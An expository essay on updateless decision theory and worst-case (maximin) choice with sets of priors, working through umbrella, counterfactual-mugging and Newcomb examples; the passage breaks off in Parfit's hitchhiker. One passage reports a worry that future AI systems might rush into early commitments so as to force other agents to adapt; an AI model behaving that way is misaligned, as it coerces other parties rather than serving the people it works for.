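# Updateless decision theory and its relation to robust decision-making under worst-case beliefs

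## Policies, updating and sets of beliefs

According to updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, those it held before observing anything, and should keep to that policy whatever it then observes. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every possible observation. In more familiar theories, the agent first conditions its beliefs on the observation, then chooses the action that is best by the updated beliefs. UDT grew out of puzzles about agents whose choices someone else can predict. An older line of work, mostly in statistics and economics, concerns agents who cannot settle on a single probability distribution and so choose whatever does best under the worst distribution they take seriously. Researchers there found what looks like much the same conflict, even without a predictor, because the plan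 that is best before an observation can differ from the choice that is best after it.

### Choosing with one prior

Decision theorists describe a choice by the available actions, the possible states of the world, and the outcome each action produces in each state. A utility function U assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The prior P is a probability distribution representing the agent's initial beliefs. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

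The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, since the walker stays dry but encumbered. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. The expected utility of taking it is 5 and that of leaving it is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

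Suppose the walker now hears a forecast that is right on 80 per cent of rainy days and 80 per cent of dry ones. The prior then covers four combinations: rain after a forecast of rain (0.48), rain after a dry forecast (0.12), no rain after a forecast of rain (0.08) and no rain after a dry forecast (0.32). Conditioning on an observation means discarding the combinations it rules out and rescaling the rest so that they sum to one. After a forecast of rain, the probability of rain is 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, and leaving the umbrella is worth 1.4. After a dry forecast, the probability of rain is 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27, and leaving the umbrella is worth 7.3. A walker who updates will therefore take the umbrella after a forecast of rain and leave it after a dry forecast.

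A walker who chooses a policy instead has four to compare, setting lotteries aside, and needs only the prior to do it.

| Policy | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Take the umbrella whatever the forecast | 5 |
| Leave it whatever the forecast | 4 |
| Take it on a forecast of rain, leave it on a dry one | 0.56 × 5 + 0.32 × 10 = 6 |
| Leave it on a forecast of rain, take it on a dry one | 0.08 × 10 + 0.44 × 5 = 3 |

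The best policy contains exactly the actions that the updating walker picks. A line of algebra explains why. Write x for an observation, s for a state and π for a policy, so that π(x) is the action which the policy assigns to x. Then

EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) · [ Σₛ P(s | x) · U(π(x), s) ]

The square bracket is the expected utility of the action π(x) after conditioning on x. Each bracket contains only its own action, so maximizing each bracket separately maximizes the whole sum, and that is what an updating agent does. (An observation with prior probability zero drops out of the sum, so the prior does not determine the action there.) The argument requires that there is a single P and that P(x) and P(s | x) stay the same whichever policy the agent adopts. Both conditions hold in the umbrella example, because the walker's plans affect neither the weather nor the forecast.

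Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the forum post that first set out the updateless approach, includes a similar check. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw an agent must state the probability that the next ball is red. The score is logarithmic, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A policy here assigns a prediction to every history of draws. Under the policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing, the agent states the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, which is 0.5 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Dai's agent therefore makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who updates after each draw, although it never conditions on anything.

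Among theories on which the agent does update, two are standard, and they differ over what the expected utility of an action is. In evidential decision theory (EDT) the agent chooses the action with the best expected outcome conditional on taking it:

EDT: choose a to maximise Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o), where o ranges over outcomes.

In causal decision theory (CDT) the agent chooses the action with the best expected causal consequences. It weighs the states, which its action cannot influence, by their plain probabilities:

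CDT: choose a to maximise Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s).

After observing x, a CDT or EDT agent replaces P with P(· | x). The two formulas give the same answer when the states are probabilistically independent of the action and the action and state together determine the outcome. The umbrella example meets both conditions. Once the walker has heard the forecast, picking up an umbrella neither causes rain nor gives further evidence of it. According to the UDT entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where the theory began, followers of CDT and EDT look for the best action given their posterior beliefs, while followers of UDT look for the best mapping from observations to actions given their prior beliefs. In the ordinary case, both approaches lead to the same actions.

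### Choosing with a set of priors

So far, the walker has had probabilities to work with. Economists call this risk, and they speak of uncertainty when the probabilities are not given. Such uncertainty is also called "ambiguity" or, commonly, "Knightian uncertainty", a name that Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, traces to a 1921 work by Knight.

The distinction might matter for choice, as an example with two urns shows. Both urns contain only black and white balls. A bettor has counted the balls in one and found that exactly half are black, but knows nothing more about the other. Ellsberg observed in 1961 that people tend to prefer betting on the counted urn, whichever colour the bet is on. No single probability distribution fits this pattern. Preferring the counted urn for a bet on black implies that black is less than 50 per cent likely in the other urn, and preferring it for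 a bet on white implies the same about white, but the two probabilities must sum to one.

One response is to call the bettor irrational. Another is to represent the bettor's beliefs by a credal set C, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" ensures that it has a worst member for any given bet. Hill's example is a set in which the probability of black from the unknown urn lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, while the counted urn keeps its 0.5. The maximin rule is then to choose the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest:

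a* = argmaxₐ min { EU(a; P) : P ∈ C }

where EU(a; P) is the expected utility of a under the distribution P. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a bet on the counted urn scores 0.5 and a bet on either colour from the unknown urn scores 0.3, which reproduces the preferences that Ellsberg found. When C has only one member the minimum makes no difference and the rule is ordinary expected utility.

A lottery over actions can have a higher worst-case expected utility under a credal set than any of the actions it mixes. This can't happen with a single prior, because the lottery's expected utility is then an average of the actions' expected utilities and can't exceed the highest of them. A bettor who must bet on the unknown urn can toss a fair coin to choose between black and white. The bettor then wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, which raises the guaranteed value from 0.3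 to 0.5.

Statisticians usually write the same rule in terms of losses and call it minimax, which chooses the option whose greatest expected loss is smallest. If a loss is a utility with the sign reversed, the two rules select the same options. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, work with losses and remark that a restatement in utilities would be trivial. Minimax regret is a different rule, which minimises the largest possible gap between the value of the best policy and the value obtained. Suppose the walker has no forecast and believes only that the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. Leaving the umbrella is then worth between 4 and 8, while taking it is worth 5 for certain, so maximin favours taking it. But taking it could be 3 worse than leaving it, and leaving it at most 1 worse than taking it, so of the two plain actions minimax regret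 favours leaving it.

The best-known defence of maximin is in Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986). *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* gives conditions on an agent's preferences that amount to following the rule. Most of these axioms are standard, for instance that the preferences are complete and transitive, but two are distinctive. The first weakens the standard independence axiom, which requires that someone who prefers f to g should still prefer f when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same payoff in every state, because a mixture with anything else might serve as a hedge. The second, uncertainty aversion, requires that if the agent is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either, as with the coin toss above. Preferences satisfy all the axioms if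 and only if some utility function and some closed convex set of priors represent them by the maximin formula. That set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all options.

This result shows what following the rule involves, but not whether a rational agent has to accept the axioms. The rule can seem absurdly cautious. If the bettor considers every composition of the unknown urn possible, the rule ranks a bet on black from that urn below the same bet on an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones. Hill replies that the set need not include every possibility the evidence leaves open, because a bettor may believe more than the evidence establishes. But a narrower set might express either firmer beliefs or merely a greater tolerance for uncertainty, and we can't tell which from the bettor's choices. Grünwald and Halpern also think the charge of pessimism is overdone. They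 point out that the minimax solution is often what a Bayesian would choose using a maximum-entropy prior (roughly, the most spread-out distribution that fits the known constraints), which people don't usually consider pessimistic.

A more serious complaint here is that maximin violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a preference between two options should depend only on what they yield in the states where their outcomes differ. Critics argue that agents who violate it run into problems when they make decisions over time. Hill calls such arguments the main battleground between Bayesians and their opponents.

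### Before and after the observation

Dynamic consistency is agreement between the ranking of plans that an agent makes before an observation and the ranking it makes afterward. In Grünwald and Halpern's version, if one policy is at least as good as another after every possible observation, it must also be at least as good before any observation, and if it is strictly better after every one, it must be strictly better before. They distinguish this from time consistency, which holds when the same policies are optimal before and after an observation.

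People can be dynamically inconsistent because what they value changes. In LessWrong's example, someone sets an early alarm in the evening but turns it off in the morning, because the reward of staying in bed seems larger when it is immediate. The conflicts discussed here are stranger, because the agent's utilities stay fixed and it only learns new information.

With maximin, the standard way to learn is to condition every distribution in the set on the observation and then apply the rule to the resulting set. What goes wrong shows in the earlier formula. The value of a policy beforehand is now

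min { Σₓ P(x) · [ Σₛ P(s | x) · U(π(x), s) ] : P ∈ C }

and the minimum stands outside the sum. One distribution has to serve as the worst case for all observations together. After an observation the agent looks for the worst case again, for that observation alone, and may settle on a distribution that would have been a mild one for the policy as a whole. The brackets no longer separate, and the best policy may contain an action that the agent would reject after updating. Grünwald and Halpern show that conditioning stays safe for sets with a property known as rectangularity, but many natural sets lack it.

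### Two starting points

The maximin tradition goes back to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory. In a 1950 passage that Gilboa and Schmeidler quote, Wald calls a minimax solution generally reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, published in a 1989 journal article, gave economists a preference-based foundation for the same rule.

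UDT is twenty years younger and began outside universities. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates its two founding posts on LessWrong to 19 March and 13 August 2009. The March post, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), describes a reliable predictor who asks for money after a coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid out a large sum, but only to someone willing to hand over the money when asked. Agreeing to pay looks good before the toss but bad after it. The August post, by Dai, did not yet use the name "updateless". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, summarizes the later version of the idea. Before receiving any input, the agent finds the mapping from inputs to outputs with the highest expected utility, then returns the output that mapping assigns to the input it receives.

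Nesov's agent has a single prior, which by Grünwald and Halpern's account should rule out a conflict between planning and updating. But their model uses the same distribution for every policy, whereas in Nesov's environment what happens on one side of the coin depends on what the agent would do on the other. Planning and updating can therefore disagree either because the environment depends on the policy or because beliefs are a set. The two failures seem related, since in both the probabilities that weight the sum change with the policy. In Nesov's case this happens because a predictor has anticipated the policy, and with sets of beliefs it happens because each policy has its own worst distribution. But a worst case is only a way of evaluating options. Grünwald and Halpern observe that in practice most agents face no opponent who wants them to suffer and simply do not know which distribution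 is right. The recurring question in the cases is whether these are one failure or two. Infra-Bayesian theory, which handles predictors and worst-case beliefs under a single rule, is the most developed attempt to treat them as one.

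## Counterfactual mugging: choosing a policy before the coin lands

Nesov's problem involves an honest predictor called Omega, which can work out what an agent would do in a situation that never occurs. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement after the toss, when Omega reports that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

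The agent decides only if the coin lands tails, so it has two deterministic policies to compare. We assume utility equals dollars.

| Policy | On tails | On heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nesov does this calculation in *Counterfactual Mugging* and finds that the agent should pay. But once the coin has landed tails, only the tails column seems to matter, and in that column paying costs $100 while refusing costs nothing.

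In the umbrella example, each bracket of the sum contained its own action, so the walker could maximize the brackets one at a time. Here the sum is

EU(π) = 0.5 · U(π(tails), tails) + 0.5 · U(π(tails), heads)

and the action for tails appears in both terms. Averaging still works as it should: the policy of paying is worth −100 after tails and 10,000 after heads, which averages to 4,950. But the agent can't pick the best action for the tails term without also fixing the heads term. This makes the conflict a little milder than it looks. Neither policy is better after both results of the toss, so the mugging does not break dynamic consistency in the exact form that Grünwald and Halpern give it. It breaks what they call time consistency, because the policy that is best before the toss is no longer best after tails. With a set of distributions things can go further, and a policy that is better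 after every possible observation can still be worse beforehand.

### Why CDT and EDT refuse

A CDT agent that has updated on tails assigns heads a probability of zero. Paying would cause a loss of $100 and have no other effect, so the agent refuses.

An EDT agent refuses to pay because, once it has seen tails, its expected gain is −100 if it pays and 0 if it refuses. Paying would be excellent evidence that Omega would have paid out on heads, but the agent already knows that the coin didn't land heads. The older LessWrong wiki's entry, also titled *Counterfactual Mugging*, likewise states that CDT and EDT both refuse and that UDT pays. It adds that if Omega made such offers repeatedly, even CDT would seem to recommend paying, because a record of paying would improve the agent's chance of getting the $10,000 next time.

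CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay after tails, but a day earlier both would have agreed to bind themselves to paying. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega's request. An agent that has signed pays after tails, because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. Omega can predict this, so it hands over the $10,000 on heads. The contract is therefore worth $4,950 in expectation before the toss, and both agents would pay several thousand dollars for the chance to sign it. The CDT agent would do so only before Omega makes its prediction, because it counts only effects that it can cause.

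Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game too late to sign anything. The agent's choice then depends only on what he calls its "ritual of cognition".

### Dai's algorithm

Dai's solution, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, starts with an agent that is a program with access to its own source code S. It receives an input X, a string that holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y, its decision. The agent can't settle what to return by running S to see what comes out, because Dai is asking what S should be.

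The world is also a program, and S is one of its subroutines. An agent may be unsure which program its world is, so Dai gives it a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. Each candidate has several possible execution histories, which are records of how it could run. If the agent cares about what happens in each program independently of the others, its preferences consist of a probability weight for each program, which acts as its prior, and a utility for each of that program's possible histories. More generally, a utility function U assigns a number to each sequence of histories E = (E₁, E₂, …), with one history for each program.

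On receiving X, the algorithm goes through the possible outputs in turn. For each Y it supposes that S returns Y on input X and traces what follows. Any program that calls S with X will receive Y. So will any program that calls a different subroutine which is logically equivalent to S, even if nothing physical connects the two. No real agent could deduce all such consequences, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for them. In McAllister's notation, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs run as in E if the algorithm returns Y on X. For any given X and Y these probabilities sum to one. The algorithm then computes

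EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

for each Y and returns the output with the highest value.

The agent never changes its prior weights. The input X only identifies which calls to S the agent is answering. Some programs on the list may never call S with X and may run the same way whatever S would return. These programs contribute the same amount for every Y, so the agent can leave them out, which has the same effect as ruling them out by conditioning.

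In the mugging, the agent has to count both faces of the coin, because its policy affects the payoff on each. Dai writes the problem as a short program that starts the agent with $100 and gives each face a weight of one half. (He swaps heads and tails; the faces here follow Nesov.) On tails, the program calls S and subtracts $100 if the answer is to give. On heads, it never calls S with the input "tails", but it calls Omega's prediction routine, which works out what S would return on that input and adds $10,000 if the answer is to give. An agent that gives ends up with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. One that refuses has $100 either way, so the difference is again $4,950.

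Omega doesn't have to be infallible for this to work. Let q be the probability that Omega predicts payment from an agent that would pay, and r the probability that it predicts payment from one that would refuse. Paying then gains an average of 5,000(q − r) − 50 compared with refusing. Dai requires only that paying make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely, which with these sums means that q must exceed r by more than one percentage point.

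Dai lists two gaps in the proposal. Nobody had a satisfactory account of how to assign probabilities to logical and mathematical facts, so the mathematical intuition is a placeholder. Nobody knew how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs, either. Neither gap matters much in the mugging, because the program is a few lines long and it is easy to see how it runs.

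### Two copies and the repaired rule

In February 2010, Dai found a different fault in his original rule, now called UDT1. According to LessWrong's entry on UDT, the rule takes the expectation conditional on the action and drops the observations. But UDT1 still chooses one output at a time, for the input it has just received, and this can leave two instances of the same agent unable to coordinate.

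In Dai's example, Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

If copy 1 choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses A, then by symmetry copy 1 choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B. Both options then appear to be worth nothing, and the copies do make the same choice and get nothing. If copy 1 choosing A instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options appear to be worth $10, so copy 1 is indifferent and may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they again get nothing.

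UDT1 could solve the problem with a suitable mathematical intuition, M. If M happened to favour A for input 1 and B for input 2, and each copy took the other's output as given, the copies would choose differently. But M would then have to contain the solution already. Dai objected that an agent could not find the solution just by considering how its outputs are logically correlated.

His repair, UDT1.1, sets the input aside and chooses a whole input–output map f first. In McAllister's notation M now takes the map as its argument, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs run as in E if the algorithm implements f. The rule has three steps:

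1. For every map f, compute EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).
2. Take the map f* for which EU(f*) is highest.
3. On receiving X, return f*(X).

The copies have four maps to compare.

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps tie for first place. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. If they choose the map in the third row, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. As McAllister notes, an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat the calculation, because it doesn't depend on the input.

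An input–output map is a policy, so UDT1.1 is the version of Dai's theory that fits the usual description of UDT. The repair changes nothing in the mugging because only one input there calls for a decision. It relies on the copies sharing the same code and preferences. For agents that differ in either, Dai doubted that logical correlation alone would always lead to a good and fair joint outcome.

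### The case for paying

Suppose Omega makes its offer to a thousand agents who would pay and a thousand who would refuse, tossing a separate coin for each. About half the payers lose $100 and about half gain $10,000, so as a group they gain roughly $4.95 million. The refusers get nothing. If agents should judge a way of deciding by how much it earns, this seems to be a decisive argument for paying.

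Whether payers do better than refusers depends on which agents are counted. Among the agents whose coin landed tails, every refuser is $100 better off than every payer. A popular slogan on LessWrong was that rationalists should win, and the site's entry on counterfactual mugging records Nesov's remark that the slogan could be read as advice not to pay. Including the agents who saw heads means judging by the prior, and whether to do that is what's in dispute.

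An agent's winnings also depend on which other agents it plays against. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, considers a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. Randomly drawn pairs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The UDT agents cooperate with everyone they meet and the CDT agents defect, so the CDT agents get higher payoffs. Dai counts this among the unsolved problems.

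The argument from commitment seems stronger because CDT and EDT agents already agree in advance that paying is the better plan, and would spend money to bind themselves to it. An updateless agent follows the plan without that expense, even when it had no chance to bind itself. One commenter on Nesov's post imagines the coin landing heads and Omega apologizing that it would have handed over $10,000, but had worked out that the agent would refuse to pay on tails. Anyone who heard this would wish to be the sort of person who pays, and if Omega predicts reliably, nobody can be that sort of person and also keep the $100 on tails.

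Another commenter illustrates the intuition with a more familiar case. A prize company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize until only two are left, one of which must win. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf. It loses, and Bob asks you for his $100. Most people would probably feel they owed it, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. The analogy is imperfect because Bob is a friend you will need again, while Omega never comes back. Bob might also well have given you the winnings even if you were someone who wouldn't have repaid him, in which case your willingness to pay earns you nothing.

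In a symmetrical variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays on both sides ends up with $9,900 whatever happens, and one that refuses on both sides ends up with nothing. An agent that ignores what it would have done on the other side can therefore do worse for certain, not merely on average. But this variant is weaker support for UDT than it first appears, because the reward now arrives in the same world as the payment. An EDT agent that expects to reason alike on both sides could treat its own payment as evidence that it would have paid on the other, and could pay for that reason even after updating.

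### The branch that did not happen

The case against paying is that the agent already knows the coin landed tails. To strengthen this objection, Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of worlds under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. A defender of paying therefore can't appeal to other versions of the agent who see heads and collect the $10,000, because there are almost none. Nesov also stipulates that the agent will never meet Omega again, so paying the $100 gains the agent nothing.

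Dai's formalism answers this by putting both runs of the program into the utility function. The agent cares equally about how the heads run and the tails run go, and a report of tails doesn't change these preferences. But a sceptic need not share them. People mostly care about the money they themselves will have in the world they find themselves in. Values that depend on who and where one is are called indexical, and they come first on the list of open problems in Dai's 2023 post. Dai concedes that UDT deals with them only by defining utility in a way that assumes the agent has none, whereas humans seem to have them.

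Another reply treats paying as keeping a commitment and doesn't change the agent's values. According to LessWrong's entry on UDT, a UDT agent should behave as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand. On this reading, the agent doesn't need to believe that the heads branch exists or care about anyone in it. It pays because its earlier self would have wanted it to, much as people keep promises after the occasion for making them has passed.

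This seems the most natural defense of paying to offer someone who is sure that the coin landed tails. But an ordinary promise requires somebody to have made it, and Nesov's agent could not have promised Omega anything because it had never heard of Omega. The arithmetic can't settle whether a commitment that one would have made is binding in the way an actual commitment is. A defender of CDT might agree that anyone who designs an agent should make it one that pays, and still hold that paying on tails is irrational, even though a well-designed agent will do it. Dai asked what the source code should be, so for him there is little left to discuss once the designer's question is answered. The two sides may be disagreeing partly about what a decision theory is supposed to evaluate.

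### Which prior, and held when

Even on the commitment reading, whether to pay depends on what the earlier self believed. If the prior probability of heads is h, paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive only when h exceeds 1/101. An updateless agent that started with a lower probability refuses to pay, even if it later learns that the coin is fair, unless its prior already allowed for learning this. An agent with no single probability for the coin needs a further rule, such as maximin.

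Nesov's problem specifies a fair coin, which hides the difficulty. A commenter on his post exposed it by adding a second being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. The agent has a box from which No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise, Omega comes out and plays the usual game. A later commenter worked through the case with smaller sums. With Nesov's amounts, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

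Now let p be one half, and suppose that Omega comes out of the box, reports tails and asks for $100. The agent should refuse according to the beliefs it held before opening the box, but pay according to those it held after Omega appeared and before it learned the result of the toss. Both choices ignore the result, so both could be called updateless. Someone in the same discussion objected that if the prior comes from before Omega appeared, it seems arbitrary to rely on beliefs so out of date, and if it comes from after the coin landed, paying just loses money. The usual answer in UDT is to use the agent's earliest beliefs, but these are also likely to be its worst.

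*Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, a puzzle from the same forum, separates the standpoints in another way. Omega runs a randomly chosen program to decide whether to put $1,000,000 in a box. A programmer writes a program that must choose between taking only that box and taking it along with a further $1,000. If her program finds that Omega ran its code, it appears to do best by taking only the box. But the programmer does better by writing a program that always takes both, because she writes it before Omega's program is chosen and her code doesn't affect that choice.

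With mathematical facts, it is harder still to say what the earlier beliefs were. Omega might replace the coin with the question of whether some distant digit of π is even. An agent that can calculate the digit may never have been uncertain about the answer. Dai wrote in a 2023 post that it isn't clear how to make the most obvious form of updatelessness about logical facts work.

An agent that refuses to update can also lose a lot of money if its prior is poor. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski (2024) has Omega return a week after the first mugging, make the same request, and explain that it is still using the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives each side one half, so it pays again. With Nesov's sums and weekly visits, the agent would have lost $5,200 after a year, while the policy's expected value under its prior was $257,400. The agent makes no mistake by its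 own standards, but most people would expect it to have learned something from the first few visits. A LessWrong entry, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited by Demski in May 2026, says that UDT works well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives a high probability, "but in some senses, does not learn".

Open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise its prior in some circumstances without updating on everything it sees. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, develop a version for agents who think of a possibility that had never occurred to them. Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice plays against a predictor, which moves first after predicting how she would respond to each of its moves. If Alice would dare whatever happens, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she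 would swerve when the predictor dares, it dares and she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. So Alice adopts the policy of always daring.

Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare regardless. If such a predictor has prior probability p, always daring is worth −10p and giving way to a daring predictor is worth −1, so giving way is better once p exceeds 1/10. A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan and risks the crash. An open-minded Alice asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of crazy predictors then, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. She doesn't condition on having seen the predictor dare, which would raise p. If p is one half, always daring is worth −5, so she gives way.

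Open-mindedness can also be exploited. A sane predictor can foresee all this and dare on purpose, so that Alice thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She then gets −1, when she would have got 0 against the same opponent by staying closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent can guarantee both that it follows the best policy by its revised prior and that it is safe from this kind of exploitation. They would rather give up the safety. They worry that future AI systems might rush into commitments, because whoever commits first can force the others to adapt. Agents would then gain by fixing their policies early, when they have thought of the fewest possibilities.

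They leave open how an agent should set its prior, whether at the start or after a revision. Dai's 2023 post doesn't include the choice of prior among its seven problems either, though Dai says the list may be incomplete. The question soon came up in the discussion below the post, where Vanessa Kosoy, one of the founders of infra-Bayesian theory, argued that the prior is subjective. Agents with a given prior tend to do well in the universes that the prior makes likely, and no prior is best in every universe. She suggested that theory might instead single out a class of priors that agree up to a constant factor, so that for any two members μ and ν there is a constant C with μ ≤ Cν and ν ≤ Cμ. Dai had already written that he would find "subjective" or "arbitrary" a pretty unsatisfying answer.

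A constant-factor difference between priors often matters little to an agent that updates, since enough evidence can overwhelm it. But in a single counterfactual mugging, it can determine whether an updateless agent pays. An agent whose prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 pays, while one whose prior gives it 0.005 refuses, even though the two priors agree to within a factor of 100.

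## Newcomb's problem with closed and open boxes: how the decision theories compare

CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, but they choose differently in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The agent may take two boxes, A and B, or box B alone. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take it alone, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time. Dollars again stand for utility.

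### Closed boxes

An EDT agent asks how much it should expect to have, given each choice:

- Box B alone: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

So it takes box B alone. A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what the predictor has already put in the boxes. Let p be the probability that box B is full. Taking box B alone is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. This is a dominance argument. One action dominates another if it is never worse, and sometimes better, whatever the state of the rest of the world. The predictor usually foresees that a CDT agent will take both boxes and leaves box B empty, so CDT agents average $11,000.

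A UDT agent observes nothing before it chooses in this problem, so its policy is just an action. In Dai's algorithm, supposing that the program returns "box B alone" also changes what the predictor's model of the program returns. The values are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box, as an EDT agent does. However, the UDT agent treats the 99 per cent as the probability that the prediction matches whatever the program returns, rather than as a measure of how strongly the choice is evidence of the prediction. Taking one box has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005.

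Yudkowsky and Soares deny that dominance settles which choice is right. The argument for two boxes varies the action while holding the prediction fixed, which already assumes CDT's way of constructing alternatives. If one instead holds fixed the link between prediction and action, switching from one box to two makes the agent poorer. They conclude that every theory has its own notion of dominance, so none of these notions is a neutral basis for choosing between theories. That seems right, but the causal argument is still appealing, because a friend who could see into box B and wished the agent well would always tell it to take both.

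### Open boxes

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, box B is transparent, so the agent can see for itself what the friend would have seen. An agent might act one way on seeing a full box and another on seeing an empty one, so the predictor's rule needs restating. In their version, she fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full, regardless of what it would do on seeing box B empty.

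An EDT agent that sees the million in box B learns nothing more about the box's contents from its own choice. It therefore takes both boxes, which yields $1,001,000 rather than the $1,000,000 from box B alone. A CDT agent does the same. The predictor can foresee this, so agents of either kind nearly always find box B empty.

The UDT agent compares four policies by its prior.

| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected value |
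|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | Take both | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take B alone | Take B alone | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B alone | 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $10,010 |

It adopts the policy in the top row, so it leaves the thousand dollars even when it sees that the million is there and can no longer be taken away.

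In the mugging the agent saw tails half the time, whatever its policy. Here the policy changes how often the agent sees each thing:

EU(π) = P(full | π) · U(π(full), full) + P(empty | π) · U(π(empty), empty)

Whether the agent sees that box B is full or empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking box B alone. Yet evaluated beforehand, a policy of always taking both is worth $979,000 less than always taking only box B. Unlike the mugging, this is a failure of dynamic consistency exactly as Grünwald and Halpern define it. It arises even with a single prior.

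An EDT agent would therefore pay not to look. It expects $990,000 if it is blindfolded, since it then faces the closed-box problem, but $11,000 if it can see what the boxes contain. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious fault, since information that an agent is free to ignore shouldn't make it worse off. People who take one closed box usually don't do so for EDT's reasons. When the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers followed EDT. Many agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning about commitment also supported taking one box when both were open.

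The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. Suppose she fills box B only if she predicts that the agent would take it alone whether it saw the box full or empty. The policy in the top row doesn't meet this condition, so its value falls to 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990. Always taking box B alone is still worth $990,000. Under this rule, a UDT agent therefore takes box B alone even when it can see that the box is empty, which happens 1% of the time and leaves it with nothing.

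### The same problem in a desert

Many people who would take both open boxes have the opposite reaction to a story by Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the bargain, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the agent would keep it. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

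Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent also prefers to keep its $1,000, since it already knows that it has survived. If they can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. By the prior, the policies compare as follows:

- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse on arrival: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −$990,000

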